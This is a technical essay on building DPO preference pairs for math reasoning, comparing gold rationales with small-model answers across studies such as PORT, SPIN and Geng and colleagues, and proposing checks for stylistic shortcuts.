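Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on reasoning pairs and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 27.45 percent with DPO, 26.91 with the likelihood term, 29.04 with DPO-Positive and 29.95 with bounded DPO. Each figure comes from one run, with a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

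Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, designed the **REDI** loss to learn from a teacher model's failed solutions as well as its correct ones. It has no reference model and no sigmoid, so a pair's gradient isn't scaled down as its margin grows. They developed it after finding that a low $\beta$ gave DPO a higher peak accuracy but made training less stable. In failed runs, the probabilities of both sides collapsed, and so did accuracy. Weighting the rejected side at 0.8 instead of 1 prevented the collapse at a learning rate that had otherwise caused it.

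The experiments began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model after SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, and used 53,000 pairs:

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.7% | 41.9% |
| DPO, best settings | 81.3% | 47.2% |
| REDI with $\alpha=1$ | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| REDI with $\alpha=0.8$ | 81.7% | 48.3% |

Most of the improvement came from using the failed solutions at all. REDI added about one point to the average over well-tuned DPO.

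The same teacher wrote both responses in every pair, so authorship gave no clue to which one was preferred. Gold rationales and a small model's drafts, however, differ in style. Without a sigmoid in the loss, training would keep lowering the probability of a wrong sum at full strength after the policy had learned to separate the two styles, but it would do the same to stylistic words such as "Sure!".

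## Effects on reasoning accuracy

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy solves more problems, so these pairs should be judged by test scores. Lahlou and colleagues report the most direct ones. They trained Falcon2-11B on steps from GSM8K, always using the gold step as the chosen response and varying the source of the rejected step.

### PORT's scores

| Training | Rejected steps per gold step | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | ARC |
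|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| SFT | – | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| DPO, digit corruption | 1 | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| DPO, digit corruption | 3 | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| DPO, Llama-7B | 1 | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| DPO, Llama-7B | 3 | 54.51 | 29.58 | 76.19 |
| DPO, Gemma-2B | 1 | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| DPO, Gemma-2B | 3 | 51.40 | 35.04 | 76.45 |
| DPO, Falcon2-11B after an earlier DPO run | 1 | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
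| DPO, Llama-7B and digit corruption | 2 | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |
| DPO, Llama-7B and digit corruption | 6 | 56.48 | 30.31 | 77.70 |

ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the scores here are for its harder part, with 1,172 questions.

If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on a test of $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.4 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on AQuA-RAT and 1.2 on ARC. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on how often only one of them answers correctly. On GSM8K, it is 1.2 points if that happens on a fifth of the questions, and 1.9 points if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

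With one rejected step per gold step, the model trained with digit corruption solved 46 more GSM8K problems than the SFT model. This gain of 3.5 points is between 1.8 and 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real, though tuning on the test set may have inflated it a little. The model trained with Llama's steps solved nine more problems than the SFT model, too few to be evidence of an improvement. In an appendix, a run that appears to repeat the digit-corruption experiment scored 58.30 instead of 58.91, so two similar runs can differ by eight problems by chance.

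The model trained with Gemma's steps solved 23 fewer problems than the SFT model, which could be chance, but the model trained with three Gemma steps per gold step solved 53 fewer, a drop of 2.1 to 3.3 standard errors.

Lahlou and colleagues report that their best result improved accuracy by 8.47 percent relative to the base model, or 4.6 percentage points. The gain over SFT was 3.9 percentage points.

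### Why the small models' steps did worse

Lahlou and colleagues attribute the difference between Gemma and Llama to size. They say that larger weak models make more informative errors, and that more rejected steps from more varied sources may help further. Their table gives limited support for the size explanation, because the largest weak model was the 11-billion-parameter Falcon, and its steps led to six fewer correct answers than Llama's. Gemma was also an instruction-tuned chat model, whereas the Llama version that worked better was not. A base model that sees only gold examples in its prompt probably copies their style more closely than a chat model does, so Llama's advantage might come from its steps being closer in style to the gold rationales.

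That would fit the other explanation, that the policy learned to recognise the small model's wording. The experiment is a better test of this than it first appears, because Lahlou and colleagues also randomised the digits in the small models' steps, so the rejected steps contain nonsense numbers in both schemes. Digit corruption puts those numbers in the gold writers' sentences, while the other scheme puts them in the small model's. If wording didn't matter, the two schemes should score about the same.

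They didn't, and the results with more pairs support the same conclusion. Tripling the rejected steps also triples the number of updates in a single pass. With digit corruption, the trained model solved five more problems, so extra updates aren't harmful in themselves. It solved 30 fewer with Gemma's steps and 21 fewer with Llama's.

The mixed dataset pairs each gold step with a digit-corrupted step, as in the run that scored 58.91, and also with a step from Llama. Training on it gave an accuracy of 56.55, or 31 fewer problems solved. Adding the Llama pairs seems to have lowered accuracy.

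The training settings also can't explain Llama's poor results. Lahlou and colleagues chose the final $\beta$, learning rate and number of passes by comparing runs on Llama's steps, so the settings should, if anything, have favoured Llama.

Other explanations are possible. Valid small-model steps without digits are still mislabeled as wrong. The small models' sentences also differ from the gold ones in length and number of sums, and lowering the probability of unfamiliar text can have side effects whether or not the policy uses it as a shortcut. Several of the gaps are only one or two standard errors wide. On balance, the shortcut explanation fits the pattern better than model size does, but nobody measured how much of the margin came from wording.

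None of the small-model rows tests the unmodified recipe, because randomising the digits hides most of the small models' real mistakes. Lahlou and colleagues found this randomising essential, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn from those mistakes.

### Other tests and other training sets

The AQuA-RAT scores are too noisy to rank the schemes, since the best and worst differ by 14 questions. The scheme with three Gemma steps per gold step had the worst GSM8K score in the table but tied for the best AQuA-RAT score, at 35.04.

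Lahlou and colleagues also trained on AQuA-RAT instead of GSM8K. Of the 254 AQuA-RAT test questions, the base model and SFT each solved 80, DPO with digit corruption solved 95, and DPO with Llama's steps solved 86. On GSM8K, SFT scored 54.89%, digit corruption 57.70%, and Llama's steps 55.57%. Digit corruption again came first, and Llama's steps again gained less than a point over SFT on GSM8K. Because these results held with different training problems, they are better evidence than any single comparison in the main table. With Mistral-7B as the policy, every scheme beat the base model's 38.51% on GSM8K, and digit corruption again did well.

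On ARC, whether Llama's steps or digit corruption works better depends on the number of rejected steps. With one rejected step per gold step, Llama's steps led by 12 questions, but with three they trailed by seven. The largest mixture scored 77.70, about 19 questions above the base model. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that varied sources of rejected steps help on other kinds of task. That may be right, but the mixture's score is the best of nine DPO runs, and its gain is only slightly larger than the error on one score.

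The paper's last test asks for the final letters of a list of words. Digit corruption raised accuracy from 16.67 to 18.67 percent, a relative gain of 12 percent. The paper describes a test of 500 items, but every score on such a test would be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, and neither of these is. The scores would fit a test of 150 items, in which case the gain is three items.

The loss function mattered about as much as the source of the rejected steps. On the same digit-corrupted pairs, DPO scored 58.91, IPO 56.40, ORPO (which combines SFT and preference training) 55.42, and KTO 54.59.

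### Reference answers over the policy's own

SPIN has better results to show. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same collection, with UltraChat's answer as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one:

| Model | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
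| After SFT | 26.76 | 58.14 |
| One more pass of SFT | 25.85 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 63.16 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 | 33.43 | 61.31 |

A gain of 12 points on GSM8K is far outside sampling error, and more SFT on the same source of answers lowered the score, so the rejected responses must account for some of the improvement. The source of each response determined its label, and nobody checked which response in a pair was better.

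OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so these aren't gold rationales, and both sides of each pair came from language models. Chat dialogues also contain few worked sums. Training probably raised the GSM8K score by making the model better at using arithmetic it already had, for instance by answering more carefully, but the score alone isn't enough to rule out new skill.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports an experiment that seems to conflict with this. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on fixed, high-quality chosen responses paired with rejected responses sampled from the policy as it changed. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.8 percent to 78.6 percent with one dataset and 79.7 percent with another. Plain SFT on the same chosen responses gave 78.7 and 79.5 percent, so the rejected responses added no measurable benefit.

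A short derivation shows why. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so the average DPO gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the source of the chosen responses and $q$ the source of the rejected ones. If the rejected responses come from the policy itself, the second average is

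$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Only the first average is left, and it equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The paper's Theorem 4.5 extends this beyond the starting point. For small $\beta$, the result is approximately SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

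Two differences may reconcile this result with SPIN's. The Tülu model had not trained on these prompts before, so it could still learn from SFT, whereas SPIN's model had already been trained on UltraChat. SPIN also samples its rejected responses once per round and trains on them twice, so the policy moves away from the model that generated them and the cancellation becomes less exact.

When gold rationales are paired with a small model's wrong answers, the rejected responses don't come from the policy, so the derivation's average over rejected responses isn't zero. The average over gold rationales may be close to zero, because SFT has already trained the policy on them and the SFT gradient vanishes at convergence. The early DPO updates would then mostly push the policy away from the small model's text. Three passes of SFT don't converge exactly, but these updates probably teach the policy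 less about gold rationales than about how the small model writes.

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) finds the first wrong step in the policy's solution and pairs it with a corrected one. Corrections that the policy itself generated trained it better than corrections written by people or GPT-4, which the paper attributes to the outside text being too unlike the policy's own. Gold rationales are also outside text. They may still be useful as chosen responses, but a correct solution in the policy's own words may train it better than a better-written one from elsewhere.

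### A larger model over a smaller one

The strongest evidence that labelling by source can work comes from Geng and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter model's answers, paired with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter sibling, matched the Tülu 3 preference data. The policy was again Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its scores on the mathematics benchmarks, beside those of the models that wrote the chosen responses, were:

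| Training pairs | GSM8K: chosen model | GSM8K: policy afterwards | MATH: chosen model | MATH: policy afterwards | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 | 63.0 |

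On MATH, the policy may have improved by picking up some of the three chosen models' methods. All three already outscored it on that benchmark, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored twice as high. This explanation fits the GSM8K gains less well, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored ten points below the policy's starting score and its answers still helped the policy gain nearly four points.

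Here too, which model wrote a response determined its label. The policy could have lowered the loss by learning to tell the two Qwen models apart, but its accuracy still rose. It could also have used length, since the rejected answers were longer on average (777 tokens, compared with 709). Geng and colleagues think some of the smaller models' answers looped until they hit the length limit.

GPT-4o was also used to relabel the best of these datasets. Its labels matched the rule "larger model wins" on 80.5 percent of pairs, which weakened the link between an answer's source and its label. After training on the new labels, the policy averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the simple rule, and its MATH score fell from 42.6 to 40.6. If relying on authorship had been hurting the policy, weakening that link should have helped, but with this judge it did not.

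Geng and colleagues used different models to test whether the gain depends on the direction of the pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling, then trained a second copy on the reversed pairs. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with the original pairs and fell to 63.2 with the reversed ones. SFT on the 8B model's own answers gave 62.7. Reversing the pairs removed the gain, so not just any DPO training would have helped. The test is weak for arithmetic, because the GSM8K score was 83.7 before training, 84.2 with the original pairs and 83.4 with the reversed ones, and the difference between the two trained models is only about ten problems.

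Correctness alone doesn't explain the results in the table either. The policy gained most from the larger Qwen pair, even though its models are only 11.5 points apart in accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 27 for the smaller Qwen pair and 31 for the Llama pair. When Geng and colleagues read the larger Qwen pair's responses, they found that in some cases only the 3-billion-parameter model was right. In others, it gave more detail, or wrote out its working where the smaller model gave only an answer.

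Showing working is a matter of style, but a policy that learns this shortcut from the pairs would become more accurate at arithmetic. With gold rationales, the easiest cue to learn is often the opposite, to say less.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off once the difference reached about 0.55. Two pairings left the policy worse than it started. Both took their chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that when even the rejected answers are much better than the policy's own, DPO trains the policy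 to avoid good answers. Taking the rejected answers from a weak enough small model would avoid this problem.

Developers of open models have adopted the idea. To train the reasoning mode of SmolLM3 (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face used a variant of the DPO loss, with answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the preferred responses and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one as the rejected responses. The Olmo 3 team used the same two sizes. This shows that such pairs are good enough for real training pipelines, but not why they work, and Curci and colleagues' results show that the gain isn't universal.

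### A proof, and how much it promises

Geng and colleagues also prove that a student model can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it, though only for a very simple kind of model. The task is to sort points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. A model that is 36 degrees off is 80 percent accurate.

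Training the student towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's moves it, on average, along

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers. The better teacher points more nearly the right way, so part of $v$ points the right way too. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions these are almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so a short move in their direction does little harm. With a student at 80 percent, teachers at 70 and 60 percent, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

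The improvement in that example is small. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the useful part of $v$ has length 0.28 and the rest has length 1.25. The student's accuracy rises from 80 percent to a peak of 80.2 percent. Moving about twice as far brings it back to 80 percent, and moving any farther lowers it below that.

If the teachers differ more in ways unrelated to the task, so that the useless part of $v$ is twice as long, the peak gain drops from 0.2 points to 0.05, and the student reaches it sooner. Differences in style between a dataset's writers and a small chat model would add to this useless part. By this account, the student could still learn, but it would gain less and training would start to do damage sooner. Language models gained several points in practice, so these figures shouldn't be applied to them literally.

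### Wider gaps and reversed answers

The Tülu experiments covered general chat prompts as well as mathematics. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that write long chains of reasoning, using only mathematical problems for training. The model they started from, Nemotron-8B, already scored 87.6 percent on GSM8K and 91.2 percent on MATH.

DPO trained the policy to prefer answers from a 7-billion-parameter s1 model over answers from a 3-billion-parameter one, though nobody had checked either set. This helped about as much as DPO on correct over incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made the policy worse, so the benefit again came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

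Lee and colleagues then kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and tried six models for the chosen ones, up to a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. A judge model scored each solution from 1 to 5 for several qualities. The chosen solutions' average lead in coherence between steps grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. As the gap widened, the policy's accuracy improved steadily on science and coding questions but hardly changed on mathematics. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy had little room left to improve in mathematics, which seems reasonable given its 91 percent accuracy.

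Three of the six chosen models were Nemotrons, so those pairs combined responses from two model families. These runs did not go badly, which suggests that a difference in authorship alone does not spoil training. However, the policy was also a Nemotron, so learning to prefer Nemotron's style to s1's would mostly have reinforced the way it already wrote. Gold rationales differ because they give the policy a third party's style to imitate.

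To test how much correctness matters, Lee and colleagues sampled answers to 3,500 problems from one 4-billion-parameter Nemotron and built four sets of preference pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Training on any of the four raised the policy's mathematics score, from 71.1 to between 71.9 (wrong over wrong) and 73.0 (right over wrong). They conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but doesn't dominate it.

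When both answers in a pair are correct and come from the same model, the preferred and rejected answers have the same distribution unless a further rule decides which to prefer. Lee and colleagues describe no such rule. Without one, the model has nothing to learn from these pairs on average, for the same reason that SPIN stops once the model matches its data. Any gain over the starting model would have to come from chance, side effects of training, or how the researchers chose the final model.

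Checkpoint selection could plausibly explain the smallest gain, because Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from just before the loss converged. If each checkpoint's score had a hypothetical independent random error of 0.7 points, the best of five equally good checkpoints would look 0.8 points better than it is, which equals the smallest gain. This bias doesn't affect the differences among the four sets in the same way, and the right-over-wrong set did score highest. But the best and worst sets differ by only 1.1 points, so the experiment is equally weak evidence for and against the claim that correctness matters.

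The science scores have a slightly different order. The two sets with wrong answers as rejected responses scored 57.26 and 57.09, and the two with right answers as rejected responses scored 56.72 and 56.63. That would favour rejecting wrong answers, as the gold-rationale recipe does, but the differences are tiny.

Lee and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter s1 model for the chosen responses, ranked 16,500 pairs by the difference in the judge's scores, and trained on the top 5,000. Results were about the same as with the full set, and coherence between steps was the most reliable quality to rank by. Checking the final answer wouldn't identify the top-ranked pairs.

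### Which side matters for arithmetic

If gold rationales are better than what a small model could write, they ought to be worth having on the chosen side even if the small model's answers teach little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues for something like this. For each prompt, it ranked five responses with a reward model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. These are the results for UltraFeedback, the larger of its two prompt sets:

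| Chosen / rejected | Chat win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

In chat, improving the chosen response raised the win rate by more than 10 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by 3. On GSM8K, scores varied by 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected response was changed, and by 0.9 points in both cases on the smaller prompt set. The sampling error is about 1.1 points, so neither change had a clear effect on arithmetic within the range tested.

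Another experiment kept the chosen responses the same and changed only how much worse the rejected ones were. GSM8K accuracy was 81.2 percent with a large gap and 81.3 percent with a smaller one. With a second set of chosen responses, it was 80.5 and 80.8 percent, respectively. Using a weaker small model is therefore unlikely to help, which agrees with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found.

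The reward model ranked these responses by how good they were as chat replies, and most of the prompts weren't mathematical. Ranking them by the soundness of their reasoning might have given a different result. The hard negatives described earlier, which Lu, Zhu and Yu chose for their mathematical flaws, did beat random wrong answers on GSM8K.

When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* replaced 10 percent of the UltraFeedback data with pairs containing the policy's own rejected responses, GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8 to 82.2 percent with good chosen responses and from 79.3 to 80.0 percent with poor ones. The gains were slightly smaller when it replaced 20 percent. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent with other evidence that the policy's own mistakes are more useful than another model's.

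### How gold rationales differ from the pairs that work

Preference pairs can clearly improve a model, sometimes by a lot, even when the label depends only on who wrote each response. This result is hard to extend to gold rationales because the successful pairs differ from pairs built with gold rationales in several ways at once.

Two Qwen models of different sizes learned from similar data and write similarly, so their answers are more likely to differ because of ability, or habits that go with it, such as showing working. A GSM8K contractor's rationale and a small chat model's answer have little in common besides the problem. In SPIN and in the runs with Nemotron over s1, one side of each pair also resembled the policy's own writing. With gold rationales and a small model's answers, neither side necessarily resembles the policy's writing, unless SFT has already taught the policy to write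 like the rationales.

Geng and colleagues also used a wider range of prompts, about 265,000 on all sorts of subjects, so a pattern that identifies the smaller model's answer to a coding question may be missing from its answer to a request for a recipe. GSM8K's training problems are short and similar, so a phrase that identifies the small model's answer to one problem probably does so for many others.

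*More is Less* shows that mixed-source pairs can give bad results, although it measured safety. Its pairs combined strong outside text with the policy's own answers, as SPIN's do, yet SPIN's scores went up. Neither study varied the factor that would explain the difference, which could be the task, the labels or the similarity of the two sources in each pair.

No experiment described here changes only who wrote the solutions. PORT holds the gold side fixed and changes the wording of the rejected step, but it also randomises the numbers. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues use human-written solutions, and SPIN doesn't check correctness. A better test would keep the problems, the policy and the small model's wrong answers fixed, and compare gold rationales with equally correct model-written solutions as the chosen responses. A second run would keep the gold rationales and replace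 the small model's wrong answers with the policy's own. Without these experiments, one can't say how much of PORT's disappointing result with small models comes from the human author, the small model or the randomised numbers.

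## Testing for shortcuts and matching the two sides

Anyone who already has a set of these pairs can test it without waiting for such experiments. A few quick checks show how easily a model could tell the two sides apart without doing any arithmetic, and another, which takes more work, shows what the trained policy has learned to prefer. If the results are bad, the two sides can be made more alike in several ways.

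### Guessing the label from length

The easiest check is to put the two responses in each pair in random order, train a classifier to pick the chosen one from their token counts alone, and test it on held-out problems. The training and test sets have to be split by problem, because one gold rationale may appear in several pairs.

A score near 50 percent means length doesn't help predict the label. With 1,000 held-out pairs from different problems, the sampling error is 1.6 points, so even 56 percent would be clearly above chance. Some signal is normal, because wrong solutions are often longer than right ones when the same model writes both, as Su and colleagues found. The classifier therefore needs a second run on right and wrong answers from a single model. If it scored 60 percent on those and 92 percent on the gold-rationale pairs (invented figures), most of the excess over 50 percent would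 come from the change of author.

The same procedure works for anything else that a program can count, such as equals signs, bold headings or end-of-text tokens.

### Hiding the question

A stronger classifier, such as a small fine-tuned language model, can take both full responses as input without the question. It can't check whether 72 is the right answer, so a high score means the label can be predicted from the text of the responses alone.

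That doesn't yet prove a problem of style, because some errors are visible without the question. In one of the digit-corrupted steps that Lahlou and colleagues print, "32/4 = 19", the sum is false whatever Natalia sold. To separate the two cases, replace every digit with the same placeholder and train the classifier again. These are the results one would expect, though nobody has measured them:

| Pairs | Digits visible | Digits masked |
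|---|---|---|
| Gold rationale over a small model's answer | High | High |
| Gold step over its digit-corrupted copy | High | Exactly 50%, as the texts become identical |
| Gold rationale over a careful edit with consistent arithmetic | Near 50% | Near 50% |

A high score with masked digits is a bad result because it means the policy could lower the loss on most pairs through wording alone.

### Probability per token

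The same difference can also be measured by dividing the log-probability the reference model gives each response by the number of tokens. In the invented example above, the gold rationale has a log-probability of −20 over 60 tokens, or −0.33 per token, and the draft has −90 over 160, or −0.56. The two distributions can be plotted for a few hundred pairs, with the policy's own samples added for comparison. The problems should be ones that SFT didn't use, because after three passes over the gold rationales, the model gives those texts higher probabilities than it would give new ones.

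It is a bad sign if the chosen responses are far less probable under the policy than its own samples. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in safety training for a small chat model. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning that it assigned their tokens low probability on average. Training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. It is also a bad sign if the chosen and rejected distributions barely overlap.

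This check can't distinguish a useful difference from a useless one, though. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen responses and the policy supplied the rejected ones. In both, the rejected responses were probable and the chosen ones improbable, yet plain DPO did far worse on one dataset than on the other.

### How fast training accuracy reaches 1

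DPO software usually logs training accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. If training makes a single pass, every batch contains pairs the policy hasn't trained on, so this accuracy is close to what a test on new pairs would give.

Suppose there are 34,197 pairs in batches of 16, or about 2,140 updates. If accuracy reaches 0.99 by update 50, the policy has seen only 800 pairs and is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from them. It has probably found a simple cue, or could already recognise the right answers. A slower rise to a lower level, like the 60 to 70 percent that Hwang and colleagues attribute to the original DPO work, is more reassuring. The average margin belongs in the same plot as accuracy, which can reach 1 while every margin is still tiny.

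D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the training curves for the two GPT-4 Turbo datasets looked very similar, so a fast rise is a reason to check for a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one.

### Scoring the missing cells

None of these checks shows what the policy has learned. Finding out requires two kinds of response that are missing from the preference pairs: wrong solutions in the gold writers' style and right solutions in the small model's style.

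For Natalia's problem, a wrong solution in gold style could read "Natalia sold 48*2 = 96 clips in May. Natalia sold 48+96 = 144 clips altogether in April and May." The arithmetic is correct, and the only mistake is reading "half as many" as "twice as many". A right solution in the small model's style could open with "Sure! Let's break this down" and finish with "So Natalia sold 72 clips in total!"

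The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside problems that neither SFT nor DPO uses.
2. Write all four versions of a solution for each problem: right and wrong, in each style.
3. Have someone check that the right ones are right and the wrong ones wrong.
4. After DPO, compute the implicit reward of each version.
5. Count how often the right solution has the higher reward.

Rewriting gold rationales in the small model's style provides right answers to both easy and hard problems, whereas the small model itself solves mainly the easy ones. The same language model should rewrite both the gold rationales and the wrong answers, so that any patterns it introduces appear on both sides.

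Here are invented counts for two policies on 200 problems:

| Pair | Policy A prefers the right solution | Policy B prefers the right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right in gold style, wrong in small-model style | 198 | 197 |
| Right in small-model style, wrong in gold style | 14 | 158 |
| Both in gold style | 112 | 170 |
| Both in small-model style | 109 | 166 |

The top row has the same form as the training pairs, and the two policies look equally good on it. In the row below, A picks the wrong solution 93 percent of the time because it has the gold style. When the styles match, A does little better than guessing. B has also learned some preference for gold style, since its score falls from about 84 percent to 79 percent when the wrong solution has that style, but correctness usually outweighs style.

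The margins give a finer measure. If being right adds $u$ to the reward and gold style adds $v$, the average margin is $u+v$ on ordinary pairs and $u-v$ on crossed ones, so

$$u=\frac{m_{\text{ordinary}}+m_{\text{crossed}}}{2},\qquad v=\frac{m_{\text{ordinary}}-m_{\text{crossed}}}{2}.$$

Suppose both policies average 5.9 on ordinary pairs, while A averages −5.1 on crossed pairs and B averages 2.3. Then A has $u=0.4$ and $v=5.5$, and B has $u=4.1$ and $v=1.8$. As a check, the average margin on same-style pairs should be close to $u$. Same-style pairs also distinguish a policy that has learned nothing from one in which correctness and style cancel out, either of which could score 50 percent on crossed pairs.

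A version of this test already exists for reward models. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies style and correctness separately in chat, code, mathematics and safety. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrote detailed Markdown responses as detailed plain text and as short answers. With three styles each for the chosen and rejected responses, every prompt gives nine comparisons. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts and that a comparison counts as easy if the chosen response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the chosen response is plainer.

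*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong response. A policy trained on terse gold rationales would probably score higher on the "hard" comparisons than on the "easy" ones, because its training favours the plain response. Anyone using the benchmark to test such a policy should therefore look at all nine comparisons, not just the hard score.

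A policy can rank answers correctly and still fail to write correct ones, so it also needs to be tested on solving problems. It helps to have the policy rank some of its own right and wrong answers too, because those are the kind it generates in use.

### Right and wrong answers from one model

The most thorough repair takes both sides from the policy. Pang and colleagues call their version Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. The model writes 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, a program compares the final answers with the gold answer, and ten pairs per problem go into training. The new model then writes the solutions for the next round. The loss is DPO plus the likelihood term described earlier. Starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy on GSM8K was:

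| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on gold rationales | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

A second round of training on fresh samples raised accuracy well above the 74.8 percent reached by doubling the number of pairs in the first round. The method also raised accuracy on ARC from 77.8 to 86.7 percent in three rounds, and on the harder MATH benchmark from 12.5 to 20.8 percent.

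But even with the same author on both sides, training on these pairs with plain DPO did no better than SFT on gold rationales. On MATH, accuracy after plain DPO was 12.4 percent, or 10.5 percent if SFT came first. Removing the author cue makes it harder to lower the loss by learning differences in style, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy improves.

The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. One round on GSM8K takes about 224,000 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. Mistakes also become scarce as the model improves. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000.

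Some cues remain. Wrong answers may still be longer than right ones, and some pairs still contrast human-written text with the model's. Pang and colleagues add the gold rationale to the possible chosen responses in case the model never solves a problem. When that happens, all ten pairs for the problem have a human-written chosen response and a model-written rejected one. Dropping these pairs would remove the second cue, but it would also remove the hardest problems from the data.

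Recent developers mostly build preference pairs from the model's own text. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair of the SFT model's ordinary chat or reasoning responses only if a judge scores the better one above 6 out of 10 and the other at least 2 points lower. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also pairs the SFT model's own responses, sampling four candidates per prompt and scoring them with a judge.

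They initially labelled candidates according to the prompt used to generate them. Two of the four came from a prompt that demanded extreme detail, and they labelled those as better in advance. But for the smaller of their two models, the judge preferred the candidate from the plain prompt in 54.2 percent of comparisons and the detailed one in only 19.9 percent, so they discarded the labels and used the judge's scores.

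### Wrong answers in the gold wording

If the gold rationale has to stay on the chosen side, the rejected side can use the same wording. Digit corruption achieves this with little effort, but a policy can reject most of the false sums it produces without using the question.

A minimal edit changes one decision in the rationale and updates the later steps to match, as in the version of Natalia's problem that ends with 144 clips. The arithmetic in that version is correct, so rejecting 144 requires reading the question. Lahlou and colleagues suggest a similar method as future work, prompting a language model to change correct steps slightly until they are wrong.

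This requires a call to a capable model for every rejected response and a check that the final answer changed. The editing model might also add its own style, such as smoother grammar or an extra connecting word, wherever it makes a change. Asking the same model to copy out the correct rationale under similar instructions, and using that copy as the chosen response, puts its stylistic habits in both responses.

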